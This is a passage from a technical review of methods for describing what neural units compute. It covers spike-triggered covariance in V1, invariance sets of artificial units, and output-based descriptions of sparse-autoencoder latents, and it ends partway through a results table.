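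When Rust and colleagues plotted the firing rate against the outputs of two excitatory STC filters, or two suppressive ones, the contours were close to ellipses. Elliptical contours mean that the cell sums the squared outputs with different weights, so more of one pattern can make up for less of the other. When one of the two filters was the STA, the contours were crescents, because the cell responded to only one polarity of that pattern. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) cites a proposal to use such contours more generally for working out how a neuron combines two stimulus features.

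The regular shapes also solved the problem of too many bins. Rust and colleagues combined the excitatory outputs into one number and the suppressive outputs into another, then estimated the rate as a function of these two numbers instead of estimating F over a dozen filters at once. They had to assume that the pattern they saw in pairs of filters held for all the filters together.

Extra filters might be artefacts of the analysis, so the team tested some by playing them back to the cells. One complex cell responded strongly to a movie of the sixth excitatory filter, as the full model predicted, whereas the energy model predicted only a weak response. When the team mixed a suppressive pattern into an excitatory one, the response fell, which a model without suppressive filters could not explain. The playback is convincing because it tests predictions that differ between the models, although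 the team did it for only some of the complex cells. They also simulated small eye movements and found their effect too weak to account for the extra filters.

Rust and colleagues think their results differ from the earlier study's mainly because they recorded more spikes, though cats and monkeys may also differ. A weak filter changes the variance only slightly, and with few spikes that change is hard to distinguish from noise. The number of filters that STC finds is therefore a minimum. The model implies that a cell is exactly invariant to everything outside the subspace, but the data show only that any remaining effects are too small to detect. The analysis is also limited to the stimuli shown. Rust and colleagues used only bars at the preferred orientation, and they note that other orientations might suppress some cells more strongly.

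### Why the subspace is unique but the filters are not

Someone who sees the recovered filters may want to interpret each as a feature that the cell detects. The mathematics doesn't support this. In the energy model, replace a and b with

a′ = a cos θ + b sin θ and b′ = −a sin θ + b cos θ.

For every angle θ and every image x, (a′ · x)² + (b′ · x)² equals (a · x)² + (b · x)², so no measurement of the unit's responses can show whether it uses a and b or a′ and b′. More generally, one can mix the filters of any LNP model in any reversible way and adjust F to compensate. All the equivalent sets of filters span the same subspace, which is why the subspace, unlike the individual filters, is a property of the unit.

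STC always returns filters at right angles to one another, whether or not the cell's actual inputs are. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a unit that adds the squared positive outputs of four filters with different orientations. Its STA was the average of the four, a centre-surround patch with no obvious orientation. Anyone who took the STA to be the unit's feature would have missed that all four filters are oriented. Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell with five pairs of filters at neighbouring positions. STC returned filters very similar to those of real cells. Some were weak in the middle of the receptive field and strong at its edges, unlike any of the ten filters in the simulation.

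To find which inputs produce the same response from the unit, we can use any set of filters that spans the subspace, because all such sets give the same answer. But to name the unit's features by looking at pictures of filters, we need a further assumption to choose among the sets. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* makes this choice by sorting the stimuli that preceded spikes into groups and treating each group as the product of one filter. It found eight filters for a V1 complex cell and four for a simple cell, and within each cell the filters were roughly shifted copies of one another.

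### The amount of data and the kind of noise

The error in a recovered filter, as an angle, shrinks in proportion to

√(d/n),

where d is the number of stimulus dimensions and n the number of spikes. Halving the error takes four times as many spikes. In V1, Rust and colleagues typically needed at least 100 spikes per dimension for a good result. They included cells with 50 or more, and the average was 229. With 16 bars and 16 frames there are 256 dimensions, so the rule of thumb asks for about 25,600 spikes, or 21 minutes from a cell that fires 20 times a second. Replacing the bars with a grid of 16 by 16 pixels over 8 frames raises the number of dimensions to 2,048 and the recording time to almost three hours. Finer pixels also tend to weaken the response, which makes spikes slower to collect.

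An artificial network or a digital twin can process as many images as one likes, but the size of the covariance matrix remains a problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input for vision networks, has 150,528 dimensions, so the matrix has about 23 billion entries.

The noise must also have the right distribution. The STA requires only that all stimuli of the same length are equally likely. The standard form of STC requires Gaussian noise, in which the amounts of different patterns are independent, so selecting stimuli by one pattern leaves the others unchanged. If every stimulus instead has the same length, a stimulus with a large amount of the relevant pattern must contain less of the others, and the variance changes even along directions that the unit ignores.

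Samengo and Gollisch found a fix for this case. For any distribution in which a stimulus's probability depends only on its length, the variance changes by the same amount along every irrelevant direction. One can therefore look for eigenvalues that differ from the value most share, instead of comparing each with 1. They also extended the method to stretched versions of these distributions, in which pixels are correlated.

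Many experiments use pixels that are either black or white, because the high contrast produces more spikes. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a unit with two suppressive filters, tested it with black-and-white noise, and recovered four filters, two of them spurious. They removed the spurious filters by grouping the stimuli by how much of the STA pattern each contained, then rescaling each group to have equal variance in the remaining directions. They warn that this correction is partial and that no general remedy exists. Rust and colleagues also used black and white bars, so their filter counts depend to some extent on the same correction.

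Strong correlations in the stimulus can also hide a filter. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* describes a simulated unit with a single filter. Neither the ordinary significance test nor a nested one detects the filter, although the spikes contain enough information to identify it.

Photographs are the inputs people care about most, but their distribution is neither Gaussian nor symmetrical. *Probing feature selectivity of neurons in primary visual cortex with natural stimuli* (2004) reports that, for most cat cells with a nonzero spike-triggered average, averaging the natural stimuli before spikes badly distorted the filters. An information-theoretic method recovered filters from natural stimuli as well as the standard methods did from noise. The two sets of filters had similar parameters, which is good evidence that the subspace is a property of the cell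 rather than of the stimuli.

The same may not be true of F. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) identified the features of cat cells from their responses to natural images, then measured the cells' sensitivity to these features in natural and random images. Complex cells, but not simple cells, were markedly more sensitive in natural images. A model with the right patterns could therefore still mispredict responses to photographs if its response map was estimated from responses to noise.

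### A model of shifted copies

If the filters of a V1 cell are mostly copies of one pattern at different positions, listing them separately is redundant. *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1* (Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli, 2015) builds this regularity into a model with an excitatory and a suppressive channel. Each channel applies a single small filter at many positions, passes the outputs through the same nonlinear function, and adds them up with a weight for each position.

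They compared the model with three others on 52 cells from the bar experiments and 38 new cells tested with pixel noise. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured spike counts on held-out data.

| Model | Bars | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, from the STA | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy model with suppression | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| STA and STC filters | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Shifted copies | 0.29 | 0.27 |

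These correlations look low partly because a neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. For some of the cells, Vintch and colleagues repeated a stimulus 20 times and used the average of 19 responses to predict the remaining one. The shifted-copies model did 76% as well as this prediction, and the model with STA and STC filters did 49% as well.

The STC-based model was more accurate than the shifted-copy model on the data used for fitting, but its performance on new bar data was only 67% of its performance on the fitted data, compared with 96% for the shifted-copy model. The STC-based model had so many parameters that it fitted random variation in the spikes. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much one can learn from a limited recording, and the gap might close with unlimited spikes.

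It also shows that a cell can depend on many directions and still have a short description. An 8 by 8 filter fits at 81 positions in a 16 by 16 image, so the excitatory channel alone could depend on as many as 81 directions at any one moment. By the standard of the subspace view, this cell is complicated, because it ignores much less of the image than the energy model does. But a single pattern and a map of positions describe it completely. This description is short because the pattern may appear anywhere in a certain region, an invariance that a list of 81 directions would not make obvious.

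### Ranking the invariances of a quadratic unit

Berkes and Wiskott begin with the formula of a unit instead of its spikes, and derive both its preferred input and an ordered list of its invariances. Their units have the form

f(x) = ½ xᵀHx + qᵀx + c,

where the symmetric matrix H gives a weight to every pair of pixels, q is a linear filter and c is a constant. If the linear part is negligible, the eigenvectors of H play the same role as STC filters, with positive eigenvalues for excitation and negative ones for suppression.

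Among images of length r, the best one must satisfy

Hx* + q = λx*,

which says that the gradient points straight out from the sphere, so that no small movement along the surface raises the activation. The number λ is at least as large as the greatest eigenvalue of H, μ₁. Each value of λ above μ₁ gives one candidate image, and the candidate gets shorter as λ rises, so a simple search finds the image with length r. Without a linear part, x* is just the first eigenvector scaled to length r, and λ equals μ₁.

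To find the invariances, Berkes and Wiskott move away from x* along a great circle of the sphere, so that the length stays fixed:

x(α) = cos α · x* + r sin α · w.

Here w has length 1 and is at right angles to x*. Because x* is a maximum, the slope there is zero in every direction and the activation can only fall. How quickly it begins to fall depends on the second derivative, which for each unit of distance along the circle works out as

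wᵀHw − λ.

This number is never positive. The closer it is to zero, the less the unit responds to a change along w, so sorting the directions by this number ranks the invariances. If there is no linear part, the directions are the remaining eigenvectors, and the curvature along the i-th eigenvector is μᵢ − μ₁.

Unit 4 in their paper is the one that resembles a complex cell, with a first eigenvalue of 6.56. The table shows the curvature along some of its other eigenvectors, and how far one can move before the activation falls to 80% of the maximum. The figures leave out the unit's small linear part and its constant. Without these terms, the activation at angle α, as a share of the maximum, is cos² α + (μᵢ/μ₁) sin² α.

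| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Curvature | Angle at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 6.54 | −0.02 | never reached |
| 3rd | 4.72 | −1.84 | 58° |
| 4th | 4.64 | −1.92 | 56° |
| 5th | 3.81 | −2.75 | 44° |
| Second to last | −4.96 | −11.52 | 20° |
| Last | −5.00 | −11.56 | 20° |

The angles measure the distance between images as vectors, not how far the stripes turn. Moving towards the second eigenvector slides the stripes sideways, and Berkes and Wiskott found that the full unit still gave 99.6% of its maximum at 90 degrees. The activation fell below 80% at 55 degrees along a direction that changes the orientation of the stripes. The last two eigenvectors are stripes at right angles to the preferred ones, and adding them reduces the activation quickly.

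Ranking the directions is more informative here than dividing them into relevant and irrelevant ones. The third eigenvector is relevant because the unit's activation depends on it, but it is also an invariance in the looser sense, because the input can move far in that direction before the activation drops much. Berkes and Wiskott argue that researchers should add such eigenvectors to the preferred input and see how it changes, rather than look at the eigenvectors as pictures. One eigenvector that looked like an unstructured patch bent the stripes of the preferred input when they added it.

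Every unit has some direction in which its activation falls most slowly, so they also needed a test of whether an invariance is unusual. They generated random quadratic units, scaled so that their outputs had the same mean and variance as the trained units' outputs on the same images, and measured 50,000 curvatures from these random units. Compared with these, 28% of the invariances of the 50 trained units were significant, and 46 of the trained units had at least three significant invariances. The significant invariances included changes in position, size, orientation, and the width and curvature of the stripes.

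Berkes and Wiskott warn that all of this describes the neighbourhood of one input, which may be atypical. If x* lies in a part of image space that natural inputs rarely reach, other stimuli may usually drive the unit. An activation at x* far outside the unit's normal range is a warning sign. They still consider preferred inputs extremely informative in practice. But a list of invariances around an unusual optimum has the same weakness, since it shows how one can vary an image the unit may never receive.

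The same idea applies to units that are not quadratic. *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (2015) starts from the best stimulus of a unit in a deep network and searches for a path along which the activation falls as slowly as possible. It compares the result with a unit that has a single linear filter, whose activation falls as the cosine of the angle from its best stimulus in every direction. A unit counts as invariant to the extent that its activation along the path stays above that cosine curve.

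### Noise and curvature in artificial networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried the averaging method on image classifiers. They gave a million images of random noise to a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. Most of the averages were recognizable as digits. The averages contain some information about what the network does but leave out most of it. When Borji and Lin used them as templates and assigned each test image to the template it matched best, 25.8% of the assignments were right, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.1% for templates made by averaging real digits.

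The method almost failed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best templates were right 0.18% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing, even though the noise had some of the structure of natural images. The network that produced them had assigned no noise images to 564 classes, and some other networks left almost every class empty. Borji and Lin used small images to save computation and expected better results from more samples. Still, a V1 cell responds to noise often enough to give thousands of spikes, while a unit that stands for "spaniel" may never respond to it, leaving nothing to average. Borji and Lin used only averages and left covariance for later work.

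Researchers can avoid the lack of responses by starting from a photograph and studying small changes to it. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the curvature of the boundary between two classes near natural images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. The most strongly curved directions that different images shared looked like small Gabor patches. This resembles the small subspace that STC finds in V1, but it describes the boundary only near particular images. If the important directions change from one photograph to the next, a deep network can have a few around each photograph and still depend on a very large number overall.

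Units in later layers probably have no low-dimensional subspace that captures their responses. A unit that responds to a dog's head anywhere in the picture depends on every pixel, because a head could appear at any of them. No direction in pixel space is irrelevant to it, so there is almost no z for which f(x + z) = f(x) holds at every x. Schwartz and colleagues list the lack of a low-dimensional subspace as one way the method can fail. They also mention that one can apply the method to a transformed stimulus instead of the pixels, if the unit's response is simpler in those terms.

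The simplest small-subspace description of a sparse-autoencoder latent takes the model's internal state h as the input. The latent then has one relevant direction, its weight vector w, and is exactly invariant to changes in h orthogonal to w. This fully describes how the latent depends on h and requires no experiment, but it doesn't identify which texts produce a state with a large component along w.

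The set of strongly activating images may also be curved in input space, in which case a flat subspace describes it poorly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* collects varied images that strongly activate a unit of ResNet50 and uses two methods to estimate how many dimensions they occupy. Principal component analysis looks for a flat subspace, as STC does, while the other method counts dimensions locally and so allows the set to curve. If the images lay on a circle, for example, the flat method would count two dimensions because a circle spans a plane, but the local method would count one because a single number, such as phase, specifies a position on the circle.

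## The view that the set of equally activating inputs is the right summary

A unit can be described by the whole set of images that strongly activate it, whether that set forms a curve or some other shape. Cadena and colleagues favor this description because they consider what a unit ignores to be part of what it computes. For example, a simple cell and a complex cell compute different things even if the same image excites both most. They add that networks build up invariances gradually from layer to layer, so the single most activating image should leave out more about a unit in deeper layers.

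The set includes the preferred input, so describing a feature by the set loses nothing. The set can also reveal that a pattern suppresses the unit, as x₂ does in the unit x₁² / (1 + x₂²). Among images of length 1, those that keep the activation above 85% of its maximum extend about 23 degrees from the best image towards a pattern that the unit ignores, but only about 17 degrees towards x₂.

Invariance alone is of little use, however. A unit that returns the same number for every image has the largest possible set of equally activating inputs but detects nothing. A description based on this set must also make clear which inputs fall outside it.

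### Curves of equal response

Physiologists measured sets of equally effective stimuli long before anyone could search for them with a digital twin. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, review experiments in which the researcher picks two components of a stimulus, such as two tones with strengths s₁ and s₂, and finds the combinations that produce the same response. They assume that the cell works roughly like

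f = N₂(N₁(s₁) + N₁(s₂)),

where N₁ transforms each component before the cell adds them up and N₂ turns the sum into a firing rate. If N₂ always rises with the sum, a constant response means a constant sum. The shape of the curve then depends only on N₁, however strange N₂ may be.

For example, the units (s₁ + s₂)² and s₁² + s₂² respond identically to either component alone, so testing the components one at a time would never distinguish them. But the combinations that give an activation of 1 lie on a straight line for the first unit and on an arc of a circle for the second.

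A computer counts the spikes after each stimulus and adjusts the strengths until the response reaches the target, then repeats the search for another ratio of s₁ to s₂. In one hearing cell of a locust, the pairs of tones that produced 175 spikes per second lay on an ellipse, as expected if the cell responds to the sound's energy. This ruled out two rival hypotheses, that the cell responds to the sound's amplitude or to its average absolute pressure. In the salamander retina, the components were the light levels in the two halves of a cell's receptive field. For most cells, the part of the curve where both halves darkened was roughly circular. For others, it had a notch, because these cells needed especially little contrast when both halves darkened equally. An older test with striped patterns would have put both kinds of cell in the same nonlinear class.

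The method gives precise results, but only for the components the researcher chose. It would find the complex cell's ring of phases if the researcher varied the amounts of the two Gabor filters, but it wouldn't help the researcher find those filters. Gollisch and Herz acknowledge that choosing the components requires an assumption about which inputs the cell treats separately, and they recommend using spike-triggered covariance first when little is known about the cell.

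### Transformations chosen in advance

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured how well artificial units tolerate particular changes to an image. They counted a unit as firing when its activation exceeded a threshold, which they set so that about 1% of random inputs would exceed it. They then took the inputs that activated the unit most, changed each one slightly, and recorded how often the unit still fired. The score is

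S = L / G,

where L is the share of changed inputs that make the unit fire and G is the share of random inputs that do. Dividing by G prevents a unit from scoring well just because it is always active. With G at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100, and a score of 1 means that the changed inputs do no better than random ones.

Some changes, such as rotating an object in depth, are hard to compute from a single picture. The team used video at 60 frames per second for these, and treated the five frames before and after a strongly activating frame as its changed versions. The table gives the scores for a two-layer network whose design already makes it tolerant of small shifts.

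| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of a striped pattern | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Orientation of a striped pattern | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Sideways movement in video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth in video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Invariance increases in deeper layers for every change, with the largest proportional increase for rotation in depth. In networks without the built-in tolerance, it increased only modestly over three layers.

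These scores can only test for an invariance that someone has already thought of. If a unit responds to a grid of any colour, a researcher will miss this unless they vary colour. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, also point out that the score starts from only the top 1% of a unit's activations. They lowered the threshold to include all the activity that the network needs to recognize images. To check the new threshold, they switched off the units below it, which should leave accuracy unchanged, and then the units above it, which should reduce accuracy to chance. Their measure covers more of the unit's range, but researchers must still choose the transformation in advance.

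### Searching for a varied set of images

The algorithm of Cadena and colleagues doesn't require anyone to name the transformation. It searches for a batch of images x₁, … , xₙ that all activate the unit strongly and differ from one another as much as possible. They used six images per unit and maximized

Σᵢ f(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the minimum runs over all pairs of different images.

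The first term is the total activation. The second favours natural-looking images. P(x) is the probability that a separate network, PixelCNN++, assigns to an image by predicting each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplying the probabilities. The team set α to 0.0005 for all units after looking at trial images. The third term rewards diversity and depends only on the two most similar images, so the search can't improve it by moving one image far away while the others stay together. Olah and colleagues had a similar idea around the same time, but their diversity term compares the images' textures.

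The distance d is not a distance between pixels. If h(x) is the list of activations in the convolutional layer just before the unit's own, then

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖.

Cadena and colleagues chose this distance to encourage differences that matter perceptually, but it also affects which invariances the search can find. If a change to the input doesn't alter the preceding layer's activations, it adds nothing to d, so the search doesn't favor it. The method therefore mainly finds invariances that arise between that layer and the unit, and it may understate those that the unit inherits from earlier layers. The choice of layer matters in practice, since *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports different kinds of invariant image depending on where in the network its search measures distance.

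The search starts from random noise and changes all the images together for up to 1,000 steps. Each image is the size of the unit's receptive field, and its vector length is fixed at half the average for photographic patches of that size. The team used half because the synthesized patterns tend to fill only the middle of the patch.

The remaining choice is λ, which sets how much activation can be lost in exchange for diversity. The team tried eleven values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and for each unit kept the largest λ at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. They chose 90% by inspecting the results. Because the rule applies to the average, a batch can include an image well outside the near-peak set. For example, five images at 95% and one at 65% would just reach the threshold.

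To check the algorithm, Cadena and colleagues applied it to the pooled model of a complex cell, with the threshold lowered to 80%, a level the model exceeds at every phase. With λ = 2, the six images spread evenly around the ring of phases instead of gathering at one Gabor patch. With larger values, the search began to include images that activate the cell less. The trade-off between diversity and activation looked quite different for a simple cell, which has no such ring.

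### The smallest distance and the average distance

Cadena and colleagues use the smallest distance because, they argue, the average would give the wrong answer. In the energy model, they write, an even number of images would have the greatest average distance if half had one phase and half had the opposite phase. They add that evenly spaced phases give a smaller average when there are more than four images.

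We can check this with six points on a circle of radius 1, which form 15 pairs. If three points sit at each end of a diameter, nine pairs are 2 apart and six are 0 apart. If the points are evenly spaced, six pairs are 1 apart, six are √3 apart and three are 2 apart. The table also includes three pairs of duplicate points, with the pairs 120 degrees apart.

| Arrangement | Mean squared distance | Mean distance | Smallest distance |
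|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite clusters | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Three pairs of duplicates | 2.4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Even spacing | 2.4 | 1.49 | 1 |

The claim is too strong. Even spacing has a larger mean distance than the clusters, and the two tie on mean squared distance. They tie because, for n points on this circle, the squared distances over all pairs add up to n² minus the squared length of the points' vector sum, which is zero in all three arrangements. The clusters and the even spacing also tie if we measure distance in degrees around the circle, with an average of 108 degrees.

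Using the smallest distance is still sound. The mean squared distance is no higher for even spacing than for the clusters. The mean distance is higher for even spacing, but only slightly. It falls by 7% if the six images are really three images shown twice, while the smallest distance falls to zero.

### Invariances in two image-recognition networks

In 2018 Cadena and colleagues applied the method to VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 19 layers. They focused on its early and middle layers, partly because they had earlier found that activations there predict responses in macaque V1 well. In layer conv3_1, adding the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images 2- to 100-fold, while the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. All 256 units in the layer were more invariant than units in a network with the same architecture but random weights, so the network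 learned this invariance rather than getting it from its architecture alone.

The 100-fold figure compares the smallest distance with the one the same search finds when λ is zero. If two of those λ = 0 searches end at nearly the same image, as they did for the model complex cell, the starting distance is close to zero and even a modest spread produces a huge factor. A large factor shows that repeated searches missed most of the variety, which was the team's point, but it doesn't measure the size of the set.

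The images suggested two kinds of unit, which the team called texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. Its response depended on the spacing and colour of the lines, but not on the grid's position or orientation or the background's colour. One shape detector responded to circular shapes of various sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

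They devised a measure for each kind. For textures, they optimized an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that every crop from it would activate the unit, and divided the average activation of the crops by that of the six varied images. A texture detector keeps most of its activation because any piece of its texture activates it, but a shape detector doesn't. For shapes, they averaged the six images in pairs, pixel by pixel, restored the original length and measured the activation again. Averaging two different views of a grid spoils the grid, but averaging two versions of a shape often gives a third version, just as mixing two phases of a Gabor patch gives one with a phase in between.

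Across many layers of VGG-19, units that scored well on one measure tended to score poorly on the other, although a unit can do well on both, as a complex cell would. The shape detectors also reveal a weakness in the common practice of visualizing networks by maximizing a whole channel instead of a single unit. Cadena and colleagues describe a unit that responds to a circular pattern with rays coming out of it. When they optimized a large texture for the unit at every position, they got a field of slanted edges without the circle.

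ResNet-50 has a different architecture from VGG-19 but was trained on the same photographs. Its early units had less varied image sets on average, and almost none behaved like texture detectors, although many tolerated small local changes of shape. The two networks classify photographs about equally well. Cadena and colleagues say that ordinary activation maximization would not have revealed the difference between their early units. This difference is the best support in their results for describing units by sets, but they compared only two networks, both now old.

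They also searched a network trained to predict responses in macaque V1, found only simple and complex cells, and concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. This negative result carries more weight than one from a test with chosen stimuli, because the search makes no assumption about the transformation. But the conclusion depends on the predictive network and on how well six images can represent a set. Later work on V1 has also cast doubt on the conclusion.

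### Learning a continuous map of the set

Six images don't show how to get from one to the next, and blending them can produce images that activate the unit less. Two Gabor patches with opposite phases blend into plain grey, which doesn't activate a complex cell at all. Even with six evenly spaced phases, the midpoint between neighbours has only 87% of the contrast, so in the energy model it produces 75% of the maximum activation. Rescaling the blend fixes this for a complex cell, unless the phases are exactly opposite, but for a unit such as the grid detector the blend is wrong at any contrast.

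Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, instead train a small network g to generate the whole set of equally activating images. Given a pixel position (u, v) and a number z, the network returns a brightness g(u, v, z). Evaluating g at every position with z fixed produces one image, and varying z turns that image gradually into another. If z is an angle, the images form a closed loop, as the phases of a complex cell do. With two such angles, they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

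Training rewards two things. Every image should activate the unit as strongly as its preferred input does, and images should differ more the further apart their values of z are. For the second part, the objective adds a multiple of

log (average of exp(s/τ) over nearby values of z / average of exp(s/τ) over distant values of z),

where s is the similarity between two images and τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the most similar pairs count. The fraction is large when neighbours look alike and distant images don't. At each training step, the values of z shift slightly at random, so that the network learns the whole range rather than a fixed list of points.

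Baroni and colleagues first tried this on model neurons whose invariances they knew. For a complex cell, varying an angle z reproduced the ring of phases almost perfectly. When they gave the network two numbers to vary for a simple cell, which needed neither, it learned to produce the same Gabor patch whatever their values. For a neuron invariant to both phase and orientation, one number controlled phase and the other orientation, so a person could vary them separately.

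The results were worse when the shape of z didn't match the shape of the set. When z ran along a line instead of a loop, the network learned only half of the complex cell's phases, because the objective pushes the two ends of the line apart. For a neuron invariant to phase and to only a limited range of orientations, using two angles for z made the network either go through the orientations twice or jump between images. At a temperature of τ = 0.3, the network found both invariances of the phase-and-orientation neuron, but at τ = 10 it found only phase and didn't use one of its numbers. A single number could trace only one path through that neuron's set, and different random starts produced different paths. The user no longer has to name the transformation, but still has to guess how many dimensions the set has and whether it closes on itself.

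The team tested the method on a model of macaque V1 to see whether it could find an invariance that physiologists already knew about. The method recovered phase invariance in complex cells that the team had selected by another measure.

### Comparing neurons by what they ignore

A continuous map also lets researchers test whether two neurons have the same invariance even when their receptive fields differ in position, size and orientation. Bashiri and colleagues first learn a loop of images for one neuron. They then shift, rotate, stretch and slant the whole loop to make it activate a second neuron as strongly as possible. The average activation measures how well the first neuron's set fits inside the second's, on a scale where 0 is the second neuron's response to a grey image and 1 is its response to its preferred input.

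The measure isn't symmetrical. A simple cell's single patch can activate a complex cell fully, for a score of 1. But a complex cell's loop contains every phase, and a simple cell's response across those phases, max(0, cos φ), averages only 1/π, or about 32%, of its maximum.

The method correctly sorted 36 simulated neurons into their six types. For the 100 macaque V1 neurons, Bashiri and colleagues continued training until the neuron's response to the images averaged at least 90% of its maximum and no image fell below 85%. This rule was stricter than that of Cadena and colleagues, who limited only the average. Three of the resulting groups matched neither simple nor complex cells. Neurons in one of these groups preferred checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes to the pattern.

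These groups are evidence against the earlier conclusion that V1 has no further major invariances, though the evidence is not yet firm. All the groups included neurons from both macaques. Images learned from one model of the neurons activated the same neurons in a second model, with a different architecture, at 89% of the level that the second model's own images reached, so a quirk of one network is an unlikely explanation. But both models learned from the same recordings, so any errors in the recordings would affect both. Bashiri and colleagues say they can't fully exclude artefacts from steps such as assigning spikes to individual neurons. They also chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images, and they allowed each neuron only a one-dimensional loop. They have not shown the images to the macaques, whereas Ding and colleagues did show varied exciting images to mice.

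## The view that a feature should be described by its effects on the output

On a fourth view, a feature should be described by what happens to the output when the unit's activation changes. The preferred input, the small subspace and the set of equally activating inputs all describe how the activation depends on the input, but not what the rest of the network does with it. A unit could always respond to vertical edges in a network whose later layers don't use its activation. On this view, calling that unit a vertical-edge feature would be misleading.

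### Structure that the network never uses

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this case against methods that analyse one layer's activations in isolation, as an ordinary SAE does. It argues that such methods tend to find features of the activations rather than features the model uses in its computations. Any large dataset contains more regularities than a network can learn to use, and because activations are transformed data, many of the unused regularities remain in them. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers (x, y) and all the pairs lie on a complicated curve. A network may process x and y independently, but anyone who plots its activations will see the curve and may think it is important.

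The post gives the example of a layer trained to compute x². Each of its ten neurons computes max(0, ax + b) with its own a and b, and the output is v · h, a weighted sum of their activations h. Only the position of h along v affects the output. The other nine directions are by-products of the calculation, and the activations alone don't distinguish v from them.

A network with two neurons has the same problem. If the neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, then the output is |x|. The difference between the neurons is x. When x follows a standard normal distribution, principal component analysis of the two activations ranks the difference first, with 73% of the variance. A unit that reads off this difference has an excellent input-based description, since its activation is x. But raising one neuron and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the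 output. The unit's activation shows whether x is positive or negative, and the output doesn't depend on that.

Real networks probably run thousands of such calculations in one layer, along overlapping directions. The post warns that the by-products may still look meaningful in their top activating examples, because they are active on the inputs that the calculation handles. The post is mainly about how to choose units, but the warning also applies to describing units already chosen.

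### Replies to the post

Several readers accepted the examples but thought the conclusion was too strong. One replied that looking at each feature's effect on the output would largely solve the problem of unused structure. It does in small networks. The gradient of the output with respect to the two neurons above is (1, 1) for every input, which is the direction the network uses, and another reader noted that the gradient also recovers v in the x² network. But in a deep network the gradient changes from input to input. A participant who had trained a system to keep gradient-based estimates of influence sparse found the training brittle.

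Readers also suggested testing a feature directly by strengthening or removing it inside the model and checking whether the output changes as expected. The Apollo team answered that this gives some evidence but can't distinguish a feature the model uses from a direction that merely resembles one. In the ten-neuron layer, for example, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.32 with v, so a push along it moves the output about a third as far as an equal push along v. The random direction would therefore pass a test that checks only whether the output moves.

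The team answered more broadly that people who reply this way concede the point, because if finding the model's features requires knowing about later computations, the activations alone are not enough. The team also agreed that its argument is not conclusive, and said this is why the title contains "may".

The Apollo team and one critic still disagreed about whether it would be an error for an SAE to learn a latent for "red square" in a model whose later layers read colour and shape separately. The team thought it would be, while the critic considered such a latent a usable translation into human concepts. The critic's position is reasonable if the aim is to know what information is present, but not if the aim is to predict how the model will use it.

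### How to make an output-based description

Besides its weight vector w, an SAE latent has a second vector, d, which is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt state h. To change the latent's activation from f to m, one replaces h with

h + (m − f)d

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Setting m to zero removes the latent, and setting it high amplifies the latent, which researchers call steering. A language model's output is a list of scores, called logits, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The effect of the change on a token t is therefore

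Δ(t) = average over texts of [logit of t after the change − logit of t before it].

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in a method called TokenChange. The method amplifies the feature in 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then gives the tokens with the largest changes to a language model, which writes the description. The paper's other method, VocabProj, normalises d, multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits, and takes the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. This takes one matrix multiplication and doesn't require running the model, but it ignores whatever the layers between the feature and the output do with d. As expected, VocabProj describes effects on the output less well in early layers.

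Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in finance and business. Amplifying it promotes the concept of war. They concluded from these two facts together that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a conclusion that neither fact suggests alone.

The approach also works for images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a model an empty image, amplifies a feature in the part of the model that processes images, and then prompts the model to describe the concept. The descriptions improved on four measures when the model was also given the images that most activate the feature.

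### Comparing descriptions from inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every description in two ways. In the input test, a language model is given the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the model under study generates one set of texts with the feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified. A language model must then pick which of the three sets matches the description, so a random guess is right a third of the time.

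The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test and then the output test. The last row is for descriptions written from the activating texts and both token lists together.

| Description based on | Gemma-2 latents | Llama-3.1 latents | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
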